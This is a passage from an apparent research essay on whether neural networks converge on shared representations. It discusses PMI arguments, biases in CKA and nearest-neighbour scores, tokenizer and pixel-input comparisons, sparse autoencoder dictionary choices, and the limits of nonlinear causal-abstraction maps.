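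They also have a theoretical argument, based on how much more often two observations occur together than chance would predict:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log_2\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" shows that, in an idealised world, networks that learn which observations occur close together in time learn vectors whose similarity equals the observations' pointwise mutual information, apart from a constant. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how many times more often two observations occur together than they would if they were independent. If photographs and sentences each give every event its own distinct label, the probabilities are the same in both, so the similarities must be too.

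This argument applies when the same events are relabeled, but not when the data is divided into different events. In the rain log, rain at both stations has a PMI of $\log_2(0.41/0.25) = 0.71$ bits, whether the log uses words or pictures. If the analyst replaces "rain in the valley" with "the stations disagree", the PMI with rain on the hill is zero, because the joint probability, 0.09, equals the product of the separate probabilities, 0.5 × 0.18. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect networks to agree if their inputs mix the original variables.

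Translation between models provides further evidence. Jha and colleagues (2025) translated text representations between very different language models without any paired examples (cited in Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*). The method relies on cycle consistency, meaning that a vector translated into the other model's space and back should return to where it started (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026, *Back into Plato's Cave*). Translation without pairs could hardly succeed unless the two sets of vectors were arranged similarly overall. But this is an experimental result about particular models, and it does not carry the guarantee that Wentworth and Lorell prove for agents who share a division of the data.

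Edamadaka and colleagues tested 59 scientific models, some of which took a molecule as a string of characters and others as the coordinates of its atoms. The representations of these two kinds of model were more similar than those of any pair of vision and language models that Huh and colleagues had compared. This similarity is less surprising because the small molecules in the test were close to their lowest-energy shapes, so a string contained most of the information in the coordinates. Among models of materials, those that predicted energy better also had representations more like those of the best model.

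The models' vectors also had similar numbers of dimensions within each dataset, about 5 for simple molecules and about 10 for a more varied set of materials. But when the researchers tested models of materials on unfamiliar molecules, nearly all produced similar vectors with little information. By some measures of overall arrangement, the models agreed more on these molecules than on familiar materials, so high agreement can mean that two models have failed in the same way.

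### Problems with the scores

Gröger and colleagues show that CKA can rise with model size even when networks have nothing in common. Two sets of random vectors get a higher CKA score when the vectors have more entries relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models give them more pairs to choose from. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs.

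Their correction shuffles one network's inputs so that captions no longer match images, then recalculates the score many times. If $\tau$ is a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour scores stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. The remaining correlation of 0.45 is a reason to be somewhat cautious about ruling out wider convergence.

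*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also finds that convergence weakens as the test requires closer agreement on distances, but that networks share relations across the whole arrangement of inputs, not only among close neighbours. The choice of measure can reverse a result. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), the middle layers of untrained networks had higher CKA similarity than those of trained ones, while nearest-neighbour scores were three to six times higher for trained networks.

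Nearest-neighbour scores also depend on how many inputs the researchers include. Koepke and colleagues compared a vision model with a language model on 1,024 image–caption pairs, and the score for ten neighbours was 0.135. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008. In a small collection, both models may match a car with the only other car. In a large collection, the vision model may find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

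Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the fall was not inevitable. The image–text score stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. Image and language models therefore seem to agree about broad categories but organise the details within them differently. Longer captions improved agreement, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

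### Shared data as an explanation

Models might also agree because people made their training data. Photographs and text both record what people found worth recording, mostly objects and events at a human scale. Cars appear often in both, so a shared category of cars is unsurprising. If so, models trained on data from particle physics or cosmology might develop features with no counterpart in today's vision and language models. Agreement between models trained on photographs and text can't show which explanation is right, because both predict it.

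The models of molecules are a partial reply, since atoms are far below the human scale. But people chose atoms as the units and designed the simulations that produced much of the data. Edamadaka and colleagues also found that training data influenced the models' representations more than architecture did. The representations of two models with very similar designs were very different when one had trained on small molecules and the other on materials.

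Training on the same data can make models similar even when their tokens differ. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared two families of language models trained on the same text with different tokenizers. Their excess similarity was 0.35, compared with 0.15 for pairs with no documented relationship. But the measure is a "fingerprint" for tracing a model's origins, so it may not reflect the models' internal features.

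### Studies that vary the input units

A direct test would train networks of the same design on the same data, varying only the input units, and compare the features they learn. Five searches of recent preprints found no study that does this for byte, subword (tokens that can be pieces of words) and pixel models of general text. The table sorts the nearest comparisons by what differed besides the input units.

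| Comparison | Other differences | What researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Images and text | Data, training task and architecture | Similarity of internal vectors |
| Molecules as strings and as coordinates | Data, training task and architecture | Similarity of internal vectors |
| Text as pixels and as subwords | Training task and architecture | Information in each layer |
| Text as bytes and as subwords | Training method and computation | Effect of averaging vectors |
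| One vision model with several patch sizes | Number of tokens | Similarity of internal vectors |
| One language model with several splits of a text | Number of tokens | Distance between internal vectors |
| Matched language models with different tokenizers | Amount of text | Accuracy |

In *Pixology*, Tatariya, Araujo and colleagues (2024) compared BERT, which reads subwords, with PIXEL, which reads pictures of text in patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Both had trained on similar English text. The researchers trained a classifier on the vectors from each of the 12 layers to see what information it could extract. Accuracy at identifying the words in a sentence was highest in BERT's lower layers, but in PIXEL it rose until layer 7. Accuracy on grammar also peaked later in PIXEL than in BERT.

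PIXEL probably needs the extra layers to work out which patches make up a word. Patch boundaries split the word "cool", for example, in different places depending on the text before it. Both models end up with information about words and grammar, but a classifier can't show that they store it as the same features.

Tatariya and colleagues also compared small versions of PIXEL that divided text into patches differently. The ordinary version showed no more linguistic knowledge than a vision model, while a version whose patches never crossed word boundaries did about as well as the full-sized PIXEL. This is some of the best evidence that changing the division can change what a network learns. But a third version, whose patches also stayed within words but held at most two characters each, did poorly, so keeping patches within words is not enough by itself.

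Wang and colleagues found that averaging neighbouring units barely affected the later layers of their byte transformer but disrupted a subword model at almost every depth. The two models therefore seem to organise text differently, although their different training methods may partly explain this. Averaging neighbouring bytes may also lose less information than averaging neighbouring subwords, because neighbouring bytes usually belong to the same word.

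The byte model's loss was very low on most bytes and very high on a few, while the subword model's loss was spread more evenly. Most of this difference disappeared when Wang and colleagues scored both models in the same units, by averaging the byte model's losses over the subword model's tokens.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compared models with different tokenizers and found consistent patterns in where classifiers could read a word's identity and its grammatical form. The models also differed in other ways, so this suggests that the patterns hold across many design choices, including the choice of tokenizer.

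*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) instead split the same text in several ways for a single model, OLMo-2-7B. The resulting vectors moved closer together during training but never became identical. This isolates how the split affects a network's processing, but does not show what the network would have learned from other tokens.

The clearest case of different features is in arithmetic. Fu and colleagues changed only the number tokens, and their models learned different codes. Nobody knows how far this extends to ordinary text, but a direct test looks feasible. Altıntaş and colleagues have already trained 14 matched models, and *TokEval* (2026) trained 1.27-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and training data but 46 tokenizer configurations.

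### Features that change with the dictionary

Even with matched models, researchers would need a way to divide each network's activity into features. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each internal vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Its training minimises

$$\text{rebuilding error} + \lambda \times \text{penalty for active features},$$

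where $\lambda$ sets how strongly it favours using few features at once. The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, explain how this choice can change the features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, needs two active features to represent a blue square. If the dictionary instead has nine features, one for each combination, only one needs to be active. The penalty favours the nine combinations, although colour and shape are the simpler building blocks.

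They trained eight sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. To compare two dictionaries, they added features from the larger one to the smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. Features unlike any in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error, because they carried information the smaller dictionary had missed. Features that closely resembled existing ones tended to increase it, because the combined dictionary included the same information twice.

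A larger dictionary is more complete, but its features often combine several concepts. When Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary, it split a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task and are unsure whether a single correct set of features exists.

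*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a 2025 paper in which Paulo and Belrose report that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features when their random starts differ. If a byte model and a subword model appear to have different features, the difference could come from the autoencoders rather than the models. A fair comparison would first measure how much the features differ between two autoencoders trained on the same model, then check whether they differ more between autoencoders trained on the two different models.

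### Maps that can match anything

Another approach starts with a proposed algorithm and tests whether a network carries it out. Researchers run the network on two inputs and identify the activity thought to represent one of the algorithm's variables. They copy that activity from one run into the other and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Often no group of neurons represents only that variable, so before copying they use a reversible map to convert the network's activity into new coordinates.

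*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be any reversible function, any network can match any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different internal activity. In experiments with untrained language models, such maps reached 100% accuracy on a test based on identifying the indirect object of a sentence, even though the models could not do the task, so the match came from the map.

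Suppose a network stores the states of two switches, each 0 or 1, but never computes whether they differ. A reversible map can replace the second switch's state with a "mismatch" variable, which makes the network appear to represent something that only the map computed.

Sutter and colleagues note that restricting the map to linear functions avoids the problem. In the switch example, a linear map can't compute mismatch. If a weighted sum is 0 when both switches are 0, and 1 when either switch alone is 1, it must be 2 when both are 1. Mismatch is 0 in that case. A linear match is therefore better evidence that the network itself has done the computation.

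The restriction could miss some information, because networks may store it in nonlinear form. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. They found that language models needed simpler maps for a perfect match as training progressed. Researchers can therefore learn more by reporting how complex a map they needed and by trying the same kind of map on an untrained network.

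Even linear maps allow every reversible linear mixture of the variables, such as replacing two particles' positions, $P_1$ and $P_2$, with $2P_1 + P_2$ and $P_1 + 2P_2$. A linear match can therefore show that a network has the information in an accessible form, but not whether its variables are the positions or the mixtures.
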